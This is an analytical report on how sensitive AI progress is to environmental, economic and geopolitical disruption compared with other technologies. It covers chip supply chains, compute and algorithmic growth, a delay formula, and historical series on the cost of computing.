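# How sensitive an AI revolution is to environmental and social disruption, compared with other technologies

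## What the question asks and how AI depends on the physical world

The sensitivity of artificial intelligence (AI) to disruption is how much events outside the AI industry change the pace of AI progress. A disruption may be a natural disaster, climate damage, a war, a trade ban, a pandemic, a recession or political upheaval. The question is whether such crises would slow an AI revolution as much as they would slow other technologies, which matters to anyone who expects both fast AI progress and more disruption over the next ten years. Some people think AI would continue to advance almost unaffected. Others reply that it depends on electricity, chips from very few places and long supply chains.

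The question is whether the same shock would delay AI more or less than other technologies, such as a new vaccine or a new type of power station. A world war would delay nearly everything, so we would learn little about AI in particular from its delay alone.

In this report, "AI revolution" means a rapid, sustained rise in what AI systems can do, large enough to change how people work and do research. The "computing revolution" is the older, broader process underlying it, the fall in the price of computation since the mid-twentieth century. "Near-term" means from now to about the mid-2030s.

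AI is currently improving very fast. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks this progress with a measure called the time horizon. METR times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and security, then runs an AI agent (a model that can take actions such as writing and running code) on the same tasks. From the results, it fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time the humans needed. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures how hard a task the agent can manage, not how long it can work unattended. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year. It was about an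 hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours, on a new and harder set of tasks.

METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts and tasks that no human finished. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Questions about delay depend on the doubling time, which does not change if an error multiplies every horizon by the same factor. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, and the data cannot show whether it did.

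The hardware behind AI is also growing quickly. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, Josh You estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI puts the 2023 growth at roughly sixfold. It sees weak signs of a further slowdown, which may only reflect a lull between two generations of chips.

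### Exposure, sensitivity and buffers

Much of the disagreement about AI and world crises comes from confusing exposure with sensitivity. Exposure is the share of an input that comes from, or passes through, the place or system a disruption hits. Sensitivity is how much the disruption changes the pace of progress, measured in months of delay where possible. Buffers can keep sensitivity low even when exposure is high. They include stockpiles, other suppliers, substitutes, spare capacity, and the ability to outbid other buyers for what is left.

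A bakery that buys all its flour from one mill is fully exposed to a flood there. If the bakery has six weeks of flour in storage and the mill reopens after three, it sells as much bread as before, so it isn't sensitive to that flood. If the mill stays shut for ten weeks, the bakery loses a month of trade unless another mill can deliver. The exposure is the same in both cases, but the loss depends on how long the mill is shut and how much flour the bakery has stored.

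Yeast makes up so little of the cost of a loaf that a baker would hardly notice if its price doubled, but the baker can't make ordinary bread without it. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the inputs to AI are similar. A rise in the price of a material far up the supply chain barely changes the cost of the finished product, because the material is such a small part of it, but losing the material altogether is dangerous. The damage then depends on how hard the input is to replace. Akimitsu cites research by Barrot and Sauvagnat on natural disasters that struck suppliers, which economists call "upstream" firms. Their customers, the "downstream" firms, suffered heavy losses, mainly where the input was specific and had no ready substitute. A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that one or a few firms or places perform and that nobody can replace quickly.

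A list of chokepoints therefore cannot settle the question. It measures exposure, and probably underestimates it, because firms often do not know their suppliers' suppliers. A record of past crises comes closer to measuring sensitivity, but a flood that caused no delay shows only that stockpiles were large enough for that flood.

### From silicon to a working model

The supply chain behind an AI model begins with quartz, one of the most common minerals in the earth's crust. Smelters turn quartz into silicon metal. Specialised firms purify the metal to an extreme degree, grow it into large crystals and slice them into wafers, the thin polished discs on which chips are made. These steps need a lot of heat and electricity, and very clean factories.

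Meanwhile, engineers design the chip. A modern chip has far too many transistors, or tiny switches, to lay out by hand, so designers depend on specialised software to draw, simulate and check the circuits. They also license ready-made blocks of circuitry from other firms. For AI, they usually design an AI accelerator, a chip specialised for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. The company that designs the chip often doesn't own a factory.

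The factory, called a fab, builds the circuits on the wafer layer by layer. One machine uses light to print a pattern on a light-sensitive coating, and others lay down thin films, etch, clean and inspect. A leading-edge chip, made with the most advanced manufacturing process in volume production, needs printing machines that use extreme ultraviolet light. The fab also needs coatings, masks that carry the patterns, gases, chemicals, polishing materials, pure water, steady electricity, spare parts, and engineers who keep adjusting the process. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, stresses that the machines complement one another, so a fab missing one class of machine cannot produce chips. A shortage of a cheap chemical can also stop production if the chemical must be exceptionally pure and each customer takes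 a long time to approve a new source.

Other fabs make memory. Accelerators process data faster than ordinary memory can supply it, so manufacturers place beside them stacks of memory chips that can, called high-bandwidth memory. Advanced packaging then joins the logic and memory chips into one accelerator. It needs its own machines, materials and trained staff, and even a working logic chip is useless for AI until it has gone through this step.

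Server makers then mount the accelerators on boards with ordinary processors, networking parts, power supplies and cooling, and fit the boards into racks. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, found this stage much harder to trace than chipmaking because it involves so many components.

The racks go into a data center, which needs land, a building, cooling, backup power, fast network links and above all a connection to the electricity grid. The connection can be harder to get than the electricity because, as Marciniak points out, a country may generate plenty of power while a particular region lacks the lines and substations to deliver it. Carpinelli and colleagues call data centers the backbone of the whole industry. Cloud companies make their money by renting out data centers' computing capacity, and data centers are probably the largest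 input cost for AI labs, which develop models. Several of the best-known labs rent from cloud companies and don't own large data centers.

In training, a lab runs vast amounts of data through accelerators and adjusts the numbers inside the model until its answers improve. This takes computing power, electricity, data, software and skilled researchers. The finished model is a file, which its owner can copy to another continent. Everyday use, or inference, also requires accelerators and electricity for each request, as well as a working network between the user and the data center.

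Marciniak describes the supply chain as a network of specialised industries, so a single line from quartz to chatbot is a simplification. But where a disruption occurs along that line still influences how soon it affects AI labs. A power cut at a data center stops work immediately. A fire in a fab affects the labs only when the chips the fab would have made fail to arrive. A ban on new chip-printing machines takes even longer to affect them, because existing fabs keep producing with the machines they have.

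### The stock of compute, new supply and better methods

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists computing power, or "compute", as one of three inputs that drive AI progress, along with data and advances in algorithms. A crisis would affect the stock of compute already installed in data centers differently from the new supply that chip makers add each year.

Jason Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's stock of AI compute grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, which means that a little over 60% of the stock at the end of that year had been added during it. Growth had been faster before, averaging about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 according to Luke Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If every chip factory stopped tomorrow, the existing machines would go on training and running models, but the labs would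 miss an addition that, after a year at the 2.6-fold pace, would be larger than everything they now have. Counting raw arithmetic capacity may understate the loss. Li also estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the same year, largely because newer chips do this work better than their arithmetic speed alone would suggest.

A failure of the electricity grid, by contrast, idles the stock of chips for hours or weeks, but may not affect the fabs if they are in another country.

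Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets the same compute produce a more capable model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures it in two ways: by how much less training compute a given level of capability requires as time passes, and by how much capability rises on a fixed budget of compute. Economists put hardware and methods together by multiplication. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) a model's capability depends on the product

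A × T,

where T is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, so that doubling either has the same effect. The product is called effective compute. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates, conservatively by its own account, that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, from better chips, more spending on chips and better algorithms combined.

The formula gives a rough estimate of how long a pause in hardware growth would delay AI progress. The *International AI Safety Report* gives growth of about fivefold a year in training compute for the largest models, and between twofold and sixfold in algorithmic efficiency. Suppose that training compute stands still for one year and then resumes its old growth. At the low figure for algorithms, effective compute doubles that year instead of growing tenfold. Making up the missing factor of five takes another 0.7 years, so the delay is a little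 over eight months. At the high figure, normal growth would be thirtyfold and the delay would be just under six months. A year without hardware growth therefore delays progress by less than a year, provided that researchers keep improving algorithms at the usual rate.

That proviso is open to doubt. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes: the move from an older network design to the transformer, which today's language models use, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Together they account for 88% of the gains that the paper extrapolates, on a logarithmic scale. Both changes save more compute in larger training runs, so they would have yielded much less if compute had stayed fixed. If all algorithmic progress were like this, a year without hardware growth would delay progress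 by close to the full twelve months. The estimate relies on extrapolation and ends before labs began training models to reason at length in late 2024, so it only justifies widening the range.

The calculation also leaves out the possibility that a lab short of new chips could shift accelerators from everyday use to training, though this would hurt its customers.

### Pace, leadership and use

The last possibility, in which customers lose out while research continues, shows why "slowing AI down" is too vague a phrase. A disruption can change the pace of progress (when the best system anywhere reaches a given level of ability), which countries or companies lead, or how widely people use AI. It can affect one of these without affecting the others.

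Which country leads in AI depends heavily on where the chips go. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. A trade ban that diverted chips from one country to another would change the race between them, but might leave the world total, and therefore the pace of frontier progress, about the same. Reports of a crisis "hitting AI" often concern one country's share of compute rather than the world total.

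Practical use of AI can lag far behind what models achieve on tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark trends with figures that OpenAI and Google have released on AI in their own daily work. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths he derives from the benchmarks are 33 times longer than those OpenAI found internally, and 41 times longer than Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, because they are self-contained and a program can score them, whereas real jobs tend to draw on prior context and involve other people. Naam's comparison is a good reason not to read the time horizon as a measure of economic change. It is a weaker reason not to use the horizon to look for delays, because a serious shortage of compute ought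 to affect results on clean tasks as well as messy ones.

The main subject here is pace, because that is what people usually mean when they say AI would or would not carry on through a crisis, and because delays measured in months can be compared with delays in medicine or energy. Leadership and use still affect pace through money. According to Carpinelli and colleagues, labs earn most of their revenue by selling access to their models, and spend most heavily on staff and compute. A recession that kept customers away for long enough would eventually affect training runs too.

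## Arguments for and against a weak link between AI and world crises

The argument that AI development would continue through a crisis rests on five premises. They come from different writers, most of whom were arguing about something else, and a person can accept one without accepting the others.

1. AI may advance within years, while the worst effects of climate change take decades. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives a serious chance of AI far smarter than humans within ten years. A preprint addressed to climate scientists, *Climate Research Agendas Should Account for Anticipated AI Risks*, makes the comparison directly: the risks from AI may arrive sooner than many climate impacts.

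2. The work happens indoors and can move. A drought that ruins a harvest does not stop a programmer in an office. As for moving, Forethought recommends spreading data centers and the essential parts of chip production across democratic countries. Its aim is to keep power out of too few hands, but the advice assumes that the facilities can stand in many places.

3. AI's buyers can outbid others for scarce inputs. Akimitsu's point about cheap materials far up the supply chain supports this. There is also room to bid for finished chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's share of the world's working AI compute at 10% to 15% at the end of 2025, so most of the chips that a lab might want in a shortage already exist and are doing something else.

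4. Software copies at almost no cost. Much of Forethought's forecast depends on this. Once one AI system can do a researcher's work, its owner can run as many copies as the hardware allows, and Forethought estimates that this "AI population" could grow about 25-fold a year.

5. Rivalry between states raises spending. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2012), in *Slowing Moore's Law*, points out that the United States subsidised computing research during the Cold War because it saw computers as an advantage over the Soviet Union. A crisis that sharpened a rivalry might bring AI more money.

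People often add that computing kept growing through wars and depressions, a historical claim that can be tested against long price series. The five premises can be tested partly by asking what each would have to assume.

### Where the premises hold and where they fail

Climate change is much slower than recent progress in AI. At the recent rate of warming, roughly a quarter of a degree per decade, the world takes about four years to warm by a tenth of a degree. If METR's time horizon kept growing at its present pace, it would double thirteen times in those four years. Even a failure of the Atlantic currents that warm Europe would take decades, and a collapsing ice sheet takes centuries to melt, so sea-level rise will not interrupt the development of the next generation of models.

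But the climate threat to a chip factory is a storm, flood or drought in one place and one year, not a change in average temperature, and a warmer climate already changes the odds of such events. Climate damage can also have political effects much faster than ice melts, if a failed harvest leads to unrest and then to a war or an export ban. The premise also covers only climate, while a war, pandemic or banking crisis could start next month. It is partly circular too, because advanced AI comes before the worst climate damage only if AI progress stays fast, and the dispute is about whether a disruption would slow that progress.

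Models are easy to move and researchers fairly easy, but moving a data center is slow, and moving a chip factory (fab) is close to impossible in the time a crisis allows. Gwern quotes Intel's figures for building Fab 42, which took 24,000 tons of reinforcing steel and about 10.5 million hours of labour. Having fabs in several countries protects the industry only if companies build them before the crisis.

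The argument about outbidding is stronger for one lab than for all of them together. Suppose a lab uses 12% of a world stock of chips that has stopped growing. If it had expected its compute to grow 2.5-fold a year, it would have to raise its share to 30% after one year and 75% after two to stay on course. Its rivals would want the same chips. The frontier labs together use less than half of the world's AI compute, so they could at least double their compute by taking over the rest. That would replace nine months of growth or more, at the expense of every other user. But they would need the money, which a recession might take away, and they could not buy parts that nobody was making.

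Copying a model is nearly free, but each copy needs an accelerator to run on. Forethought's figure of 25-fold annual growth in the AI population is the product of 2.5-fold growth in hardware for running models and tenfold growth in efficiency. Forethought ties the efficiency growth to effective training compute, which grows partly because training runs use more hardware. If all hardware growth stopped, only the gain from better training algorithms would remain, which Forethought puts at about threefold a year. The AI population would then grow about threefold a year rather than 25-fold. That is still very fast compared with the world's total research effort, which grows by less than 5% a year.

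Gwern's conclusion about rivalry does not support the premise. Chips improved steadily for sixty years in which the United States, Japan and Taiwan saw no major war at home, so we can infer little from this record about how the industry would fare in one. The Cold War raised budgets without damaging the factories. Rivalry also leads to export bans, and governments have sometimes turned against a technology altogether. Gwern cites Ming China, which gave up its great sea expeditions, and Tokugawa Japan, which suppressed firearms.

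### Few factories and rising costs

The case against a weak link starts with hardware. AI software needs ever more chips, which come from a few costly factories. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* supports the claim about demand for chips by showing that training with more compute, power and data has consistently produced better systems. Gwern's essay, updated since 2012, is an early and detailed statement of the claim about factories.

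Gwern compares the chip industry to a bow tie because many skills, tools and materials go in and chips for every kind of product come out, but everything passes through a small group of factories in the middle. Fewer than 14 companies did most of the world's chip manufacturing. The number of manufacturers shrinks with each generation of technology, and Gwern cites a count that fell from 20 at the 130-nanometre generation to five at 22/20 nanometres.

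The rising cost of chip fabs limits how many firms can build them. A fab cost about $1.5 billion in 1998, $2 billion in 2004 and $5 billion in 2010, before adjusting for inflation. In 2017 the head of the chip maker GlobalFoundries estimated that a 5-nanometre plant would cost $14 billion to $18 billion. Moore's second law, an industry saying, holds that the cost of a fab doubles every three or four years. Gwern's figures for 1998 to 2010 imply that it doubles in about seven years, but few firms can keep up even with that.

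Gwern thinks smaller factories could not solve the problem by spreading the risk, because of the experience curve, the regular fall in cost as a manufacturer makes more of something. A firm that produces in huge volume learns faster and makes better chips more cheaply. Splitting production among many small plants would lose that advantage and itself cause a slowdown, since chips would become more expensive and improve more slowly.

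Companies kept paying for such expensive plants, although Gwern suspected they would stop because the plants would be bad business. Gwern also records an objection that has held up: a plant's worth depends on the value of the chips it makes, so one that makes enough of them can be worth almost any price.

The argument about concentration has held up better, but it concerns exposure to disruption and leaves open how long a disruption would last. When a plant is lost, other plants raise output as prices rise, buyers cut back on less urgent uses, and companies build the next plant with the danger in mind. These responses work well in an industry with twenty manufacturers, but much less well for leading-edge chips, because the few other makers may lack both the manufacturing process and the spare capacity.

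### Complexity and collapse

A broader argument treats the complexity of the whole economy as the danger. The EA Forum reference page *Fragile world hypothesis/polycrises* defines the fragile world hypothesis as the claim that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, systems will become more and more fragile until a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain. In a weaker version, collapse might be avoidable but would still deserve as much concern as extinction, because rebuilding an industrial society even once would be very hard, each further recovery might be harder, and the resulting society might have worse values.

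The hypothesis gives almost no information about the next ten years. Collapse becomes nearly certain over a long enough period if the yearly risk never falls below some fixed level above zero. A 1% chance each year gives about 10% over a decade and 95% over three centuries, but a 0.01% chance each year also approaches certainty eventually, and the hypothesis is compatible with both. It also concerns an event that would stop every technology, so it can't show whether AI is more sensitive than the others.

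The related idea of a polycrisis is more useful. Lawrence, Janzwood and Homer-Dixon, quoted on the EA Forum, define it as crises in several global systems that become entangled and together do more harm than they would separately. Entangled crises can make buffers fail together. Suppose a lab can get through a chip shortage either by outbidding others or by using a second supplier, and each option has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the lab loses both options 1% of the time. If one event, such as a war that also causes a financial crash, tends to knock out both, the figure can be as high as 10%. The five premises therefore look safer when tested against one shock at a time than against several at once.

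### How much delay a halt in chip supply would cause

The more AI progress comes from new hardware rather than better methods, the more a halt in new chips would set it back.

Let hardware grow by a factor h each year, and algorithmic efficiency by a factor a. Effective compute normally grows by h × a. Now suppose that the supply of new chips stops for T years (T is a length of time here) and then resumes at its old level and growth. Hardware ends up behind by a factor of h multiplied by itself T times, or h^T. Algorithms have improved as usual, so nothing is missing there. The delay is the time that effective compute needs, at its normal pace, to grow by the missing factor:

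delay = T × ln h / (ln h + ln a)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the fraction is the share of growth that comes from hardware.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts h, the yearly growth factor for computing power sold, at 2.5, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts a at 6. Their natural logarithms are 0.92 and 1.79, so hardware accounts for 0.92 out of 2.71, or 34%. A 12-month halt would then delay progress by about four months, and a 20-month halt by about seven. Twenty months without any new AI chips would be an extreme event, the sort people have in mind when they forecast a war over Taiwan.

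These delays are shorter than the six to eight months calculated from fivefold growth in training compute. The fivefold rate describes the largest training runs, which can grow faster than the chip supply as long as labs devote a rising share of the world's chips to a single run. The 2.5-fold rate is better suited to a disruption of the whole chip supply.

The value of a is less certain than h. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an older estimate by Ho and colleagues of about threefold a year for 2012 to 2023. Its analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 gives 16-fold to 60-fold a year. That range describes catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed to match an existing level of ability falls. Followers can learn from the leaders, so the high figures probably overstate progress at the frontier.

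| Yearly gain from algorithms (a) | Basis | Delay from a 12-month halt | Delay from a 20-month halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algorithmic progress stops too | 12 months | 20 months |
| 3 | Ho and colleagues' older estimate | 5.5 months | 9.1 months |
| 6 | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 4.1 months | 6.8 months |
| 16 | Low end of MIRI's catch-up range | 3.0 months | 5.0 months |
| 60 | High end of MIRI's catch-up range | 2.2 months | 3.7 months |

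Evidence from inside a lab also suggests that algorithms play a large role. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders had usually guessed higher. Yet Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. If that is right, the formula has a serious weakness, because in it algorithms can improve at full speed with no new chips.

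### Whether algorithms can improve without new chips

Researchers find better methods through experiments that need accelerators. If a halt in chip supply also stopped algorithmic progress, a would be 1, its logarithm would be zero, and the delay would be the full T.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model around this objection. Algorithmic efficiency A improves at a rate

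dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is the compute that labs spend on experiments, λ measures how much more experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. Under these assumptions, algorithms improve steadily only while E grows. If growth in compute halves, growth in the time horizon halves as well. The team applied the model to OpenAI's own spending forecast, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For month-long tasks at 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

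Even in this model, labs keep experimenting on their old machines when chip deliveries stop, but progress slows because ideas get harder to find and the experiments no longer grow to compensate. With λ set to 1 and the growth rates used above, algorithms would still improve about 3.6-fold in a year without new chips, instead of sixfold. Effective compute would be a little over six months behind when deliveries resumed. The gap would then widen towards twelve months, because the level of algorithms in the model eventually depends on the amount of compute for experiments, which would be a year behind.

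There is little evidence for the part of the model that matters most here. Whitfill and colleagues tested whether the time horizon rises regularly with training compute when the algorithms stay the same, and found a good fit across 30 data points from two families of open models. This does not test whether algorithms depend on experiments in the way the equation requires. The model also leaves out the work of researchers, human or AI. The time horizon now doubles in about half the seven months that the model assumed, while growth in chip sales has slowed. This doesn't refute the model, because one lab's research compute can grow faster than the world supply, but it is hard to reconcile with a simple proportional link.

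*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in training two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute used to develop each from the paper that introduced it. A cap of eight H100s, a widely used Nvidia accelerator, would still have allowed about half of them. Every model in the paper that introduced the transformer was trained on a single machine with eight older chips. A halt in chip supply would be far less restrictive than such a cap because it would leave the existing stock in place, which Epoch AI estimates is equivalent to around 20 million H100s.

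Barnett's counts understate the compute that research uses. They leave out failed experiments, most later tests of whether an idea holds up in larger models, and private labs' unpublished work. The compute behind the innovations also grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. If the trend holds, a typical innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. That is still a tiny share of the world's stock, so the shortage would hurt research mainly by leaving less compute for failed experiments and large runs to confirm results.

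Large training runs also matter because methods such as the transformer save more compute at scale, by a factor of 10 to 50 in large models according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. Its case study is DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese lab trained on a modest number of chips under American export controls. The lab's most useful innovations work best at scale, so this impressive result is poor evidence that research could thrive on very little compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that such methods would make progress on fixed compute slower than past figures suggest. But he expects the difference to be small, because companies probably measure their algorithmic gains every few months, when the scale of training has barely changed.

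Between full independence and strict dependence lies a formula that Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, takes from Ryan Greenblatt. Software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

where labour includes work by AI. Halving research compute would slow software progress by about 27%, and cutting it by three quarters would slow it by about 46%. On this formula a lab that kept its chips and its staff would also keep its pace. It would lose only the acceleration that more chips would have brought.

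That acceleration may be large. Anthropic develops its AI about twice as fast as it did a year ago, according to a METR analysis covered in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR attributes 80% of the speed-up to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that AI accounts for less than half, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments, and that compute also contributes to the speed-up. The disagreement matters for predicting the effect of a chip shortage, because AI researchers could keep working on old chips, but compute for experiments would stop growing.

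If AI does enough of the research, chips could matter much less. In the simulations in GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, also by Tadepalli, AI progress keeps accelerating by itself with a fixed amount of compute and human labour 49% of the time. In those cases, a year without new chips might slow progress very little.

How labs divide a fixed stock of chips would matter too. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting research on new capabilities to 15% of a company's compute from January 2027, and roughly estimates that this would delay a self-reinforcing acceleration of AI research by a year. This would be a deliberate policy, but a lab that was short of chips and afraid of losing customers might cut research in the same way.

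For a one-year halt, a four-month delay is near the low end and a twelve-month delay is the worst case. I think the delay would be nearer the low end for a short halt, because researchers would have tens of millions of chips to experiment on, and nearer the full length of the halt if it lasted several years.

### The other doubtful assumptions

In the formula, supply resumes at its old level after a halt. If factories elsewhere kept expanding, or designers kept improving the next chip, supply could instead return at the level it would have reached anyway. After a one-year halt, the four-month lag would then shrink to little more than one month within a year, because the missing chips would be a shrinking share of a growing stock. If the disruption had ruined factories or scattered their engineers, supply would return more slowly and at a lower level, and the lag would keep growing after the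 halt ended.

Old chips also have to keep working, because their owners could not replace failed accelerators during a halt. If a tenth of the stock failed in a year, the delay from a 12-month halt would rise from 4.1 months to 4.5, and if a quarter failed, to 5.3. Ordinary wear therefore matters less than the uncertainty about algorithms, unless the same crisis also cuts off spare parts or electricity. Each month that most of the world's accelerators stood idle for lack of power would delay progress by nearly a month.

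## Computing through wars and depressions: the long-run series

The best-known evidence that crises do not affect progress in computing is a chart that Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, published in a 1999 book. The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson has updated it several times. It plots how much computation a fixed sum could buy, from the tabulating machine of the 1890 American census to today's AI chips, and the points climb in a smooth curve. In October 2009, with the economy still weak after the 2008 crash, Jurvetson told a Stanford audience that there seemed to be "absolutely no coupling to the economy". According to the transcript in Stanford eCorner's *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology* (2009), he added that the Great Depression and both world wars had had no meaningful impact on the trend. Jurvetson repeats the point about the economy in steve.blog's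 *The Moore's Law Update for 128 Years* (2024).

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (Kurzweil, 2005) treats recessions, including the Great Depression, as a weak cycle on top of exponential growth, after which the economy "snaps back" to where it would have been anyway. If that were true of computing, a crisis would cause no lasting delay. A weaker claim is that growth resumes at its old rate without catching up, so a two-year interruption makes every later machine two years late. Both claims fit a chart that looks smooth over a century, but only the first would mean that AI is insensitive to disruption.

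### What goes into the chart

Each point represents the machine that offered the most calculations per second for $1,000 in its day, in constant dollars. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line, and each tick stands for a hundredfold improvement. The 2024 version shows an improvement by a factor of 10^21 over 128 years. Jurvetson leaves out thousands of weaker machines, including everything Intel made in the previous 15 years, and one of his points is a prediction for 2026.

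Plotting only the best machines shows what engineers could achieve, but it is a poor way to look for disruptions. A war could stop nine tenths of all production without moving the line, as long as somebody somewhere still built one good computer. If nobody did for several years, the chart would have no point for that period, and readers would mentally connect the points on either side. Jurvetson accepts on steve.blog that adoption, revenue and profits may swing wildly while the trend continues. Those swings matter a great deal for AI because labs need huge numbers of accelerators.

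Kurzweil's curve also bends upwards. By his account computing power per dollar doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by 2005. He fitted this formula to the century's machines:

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

where S is calculations per second for $1,000. It implies a gain of about 6,000-fold between 1900 and 1940, the years that contain the First World War and the Depression.

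### A slow century, then a break

The economist William Nordhaus found nothing like that gain. He started from a list of machines compiled by the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose data also appear in *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm*, the list of sources for Kurzweil's chart. Moravec had documented little of his list, and some of it was wrong, so Nordhaus and an assistant went back to the original records and added more machines. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007), the final study, covers 253 devices.

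Nordhaus measured computing performance relative to a person with a pencil who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. He rated adding machines by the time they took to add, early computers by formulas that combine arithmetic speed with memory and the length of the numbers a machine could handle, and recent computers by their scores on standard test programs. Linking such different measures could have introduced a large error, so a colleague checked the index by running 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions on a Dell computer. The computer was 470 billion times as powerful as the person with the pencil by this test, and 410 billion times by the index. The cost of a calculation includes running costs and a yearly charge for the machine, based on 10% interest, 10% depreciation and 2,000 hours of use.

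*The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2001), the working paper that preceded the 2007 study, reports perhaps a tenfold improvement in the century before the Second World War and growth of 55% a year from 1940 to 2001. In the 2007 study, 1944 fits best as the date of the break, though the neighbouring years fit almost as well. A contest in Tokyo in 1946 gives some idea of how little had changed before then. A Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's most expert operator of an electric calculator in Japan in four of five events.

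*The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2002), a later version, lists the machines one by one. The cheapest calculations before the 1940s came from a tabulator of 1907. None of the twelve machines dated between 1911 and 1941 matched it. The first to beat it was the Atanasoff-Berry computer of 1942, at about a third of the cost per calculation. Under Jurvetson's rule of counting only the best machine, there was no progress from 1907 to 1942.

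The early figures are rough. Nordhaus warns that estimates for the same machine can differ by a factor of three, and he considered the data reasonably reliable for only 12 of the 32 technologies from before 1940. His 2002 list has no machines between 1911 and 1919. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* notes that the vertical axis of the 2001 chart seems to be wrong by around seven powers of ten, although an error that multiplies every point equally would not change the growth rates. A factor of three could hide a modest improvement between the wars, but it is too small to explain the difference between a tenfold gain and a 6,000-fold one.

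The record can't show that computing grew through the Depression unharmed, because computing was hardly growing then anyway. A tenfold gain in a century is 2.3% a year. If all progress had stopped from 1929 to 1941, machines would have been behind by a factor of only 1.3, far too little to detect in data this poor.

### Did the war speed computing up?

The Second World War also affected computing, raising its growth from about 2% a year to more than 50%. Governments needed to calculate artillery tables, break ciphers and do calculations for atomic weapons, so they paid for machines that no ordinary office would have bought. A Burroughs adding machine cost $359 in 1905. Colossus, the British codebreaking machine of 1943, cost about $100,000, and ENIAC, the electronic computer that the US Army paid for, cost $487,000. Yet a calculation cost about a fourteenth as much on ENIAC as on the 1907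 tabulator, and by 1948 it cost a sixtieth as much on a commercial IBM machine.

This is only one war, though, and the First World War had no such effect. Work on the new machines had also begun before the fighting reached their inventors. Bell Labs had a computer made of telephone relays by 1939, Konrad Zuse was building machines in Berlin, and John Atanasoff and Clifford Berry had begun theirs in Iowa. The war cut some of this work short. Atanasoff left for naval research in 1942 and never went back to his computer, and bombs destroyed Zuse's Z3 in 1943. Military money probably brought electronic computing forward by some years, mainly in Britain and the United States, but we can't know how many because there is no 1940s without the war to compare.

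### Smooth lines and missing years

The Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi has challenged Moore's law, the exponential trend named after Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore, who observed that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Kling, in *The Pessimist*, quotes Tuomi as arguing that strictly speaking no such law exists, and that most accounts of it are historically inaccurate and stretch it "far beyond available empirical evidence". For example, Nordhaus attributes the usual doubling time of 18 months to Moore, but Jurvetson insists that Moore never gave that figure. In 1965 Moore predicted a doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted one every two years.

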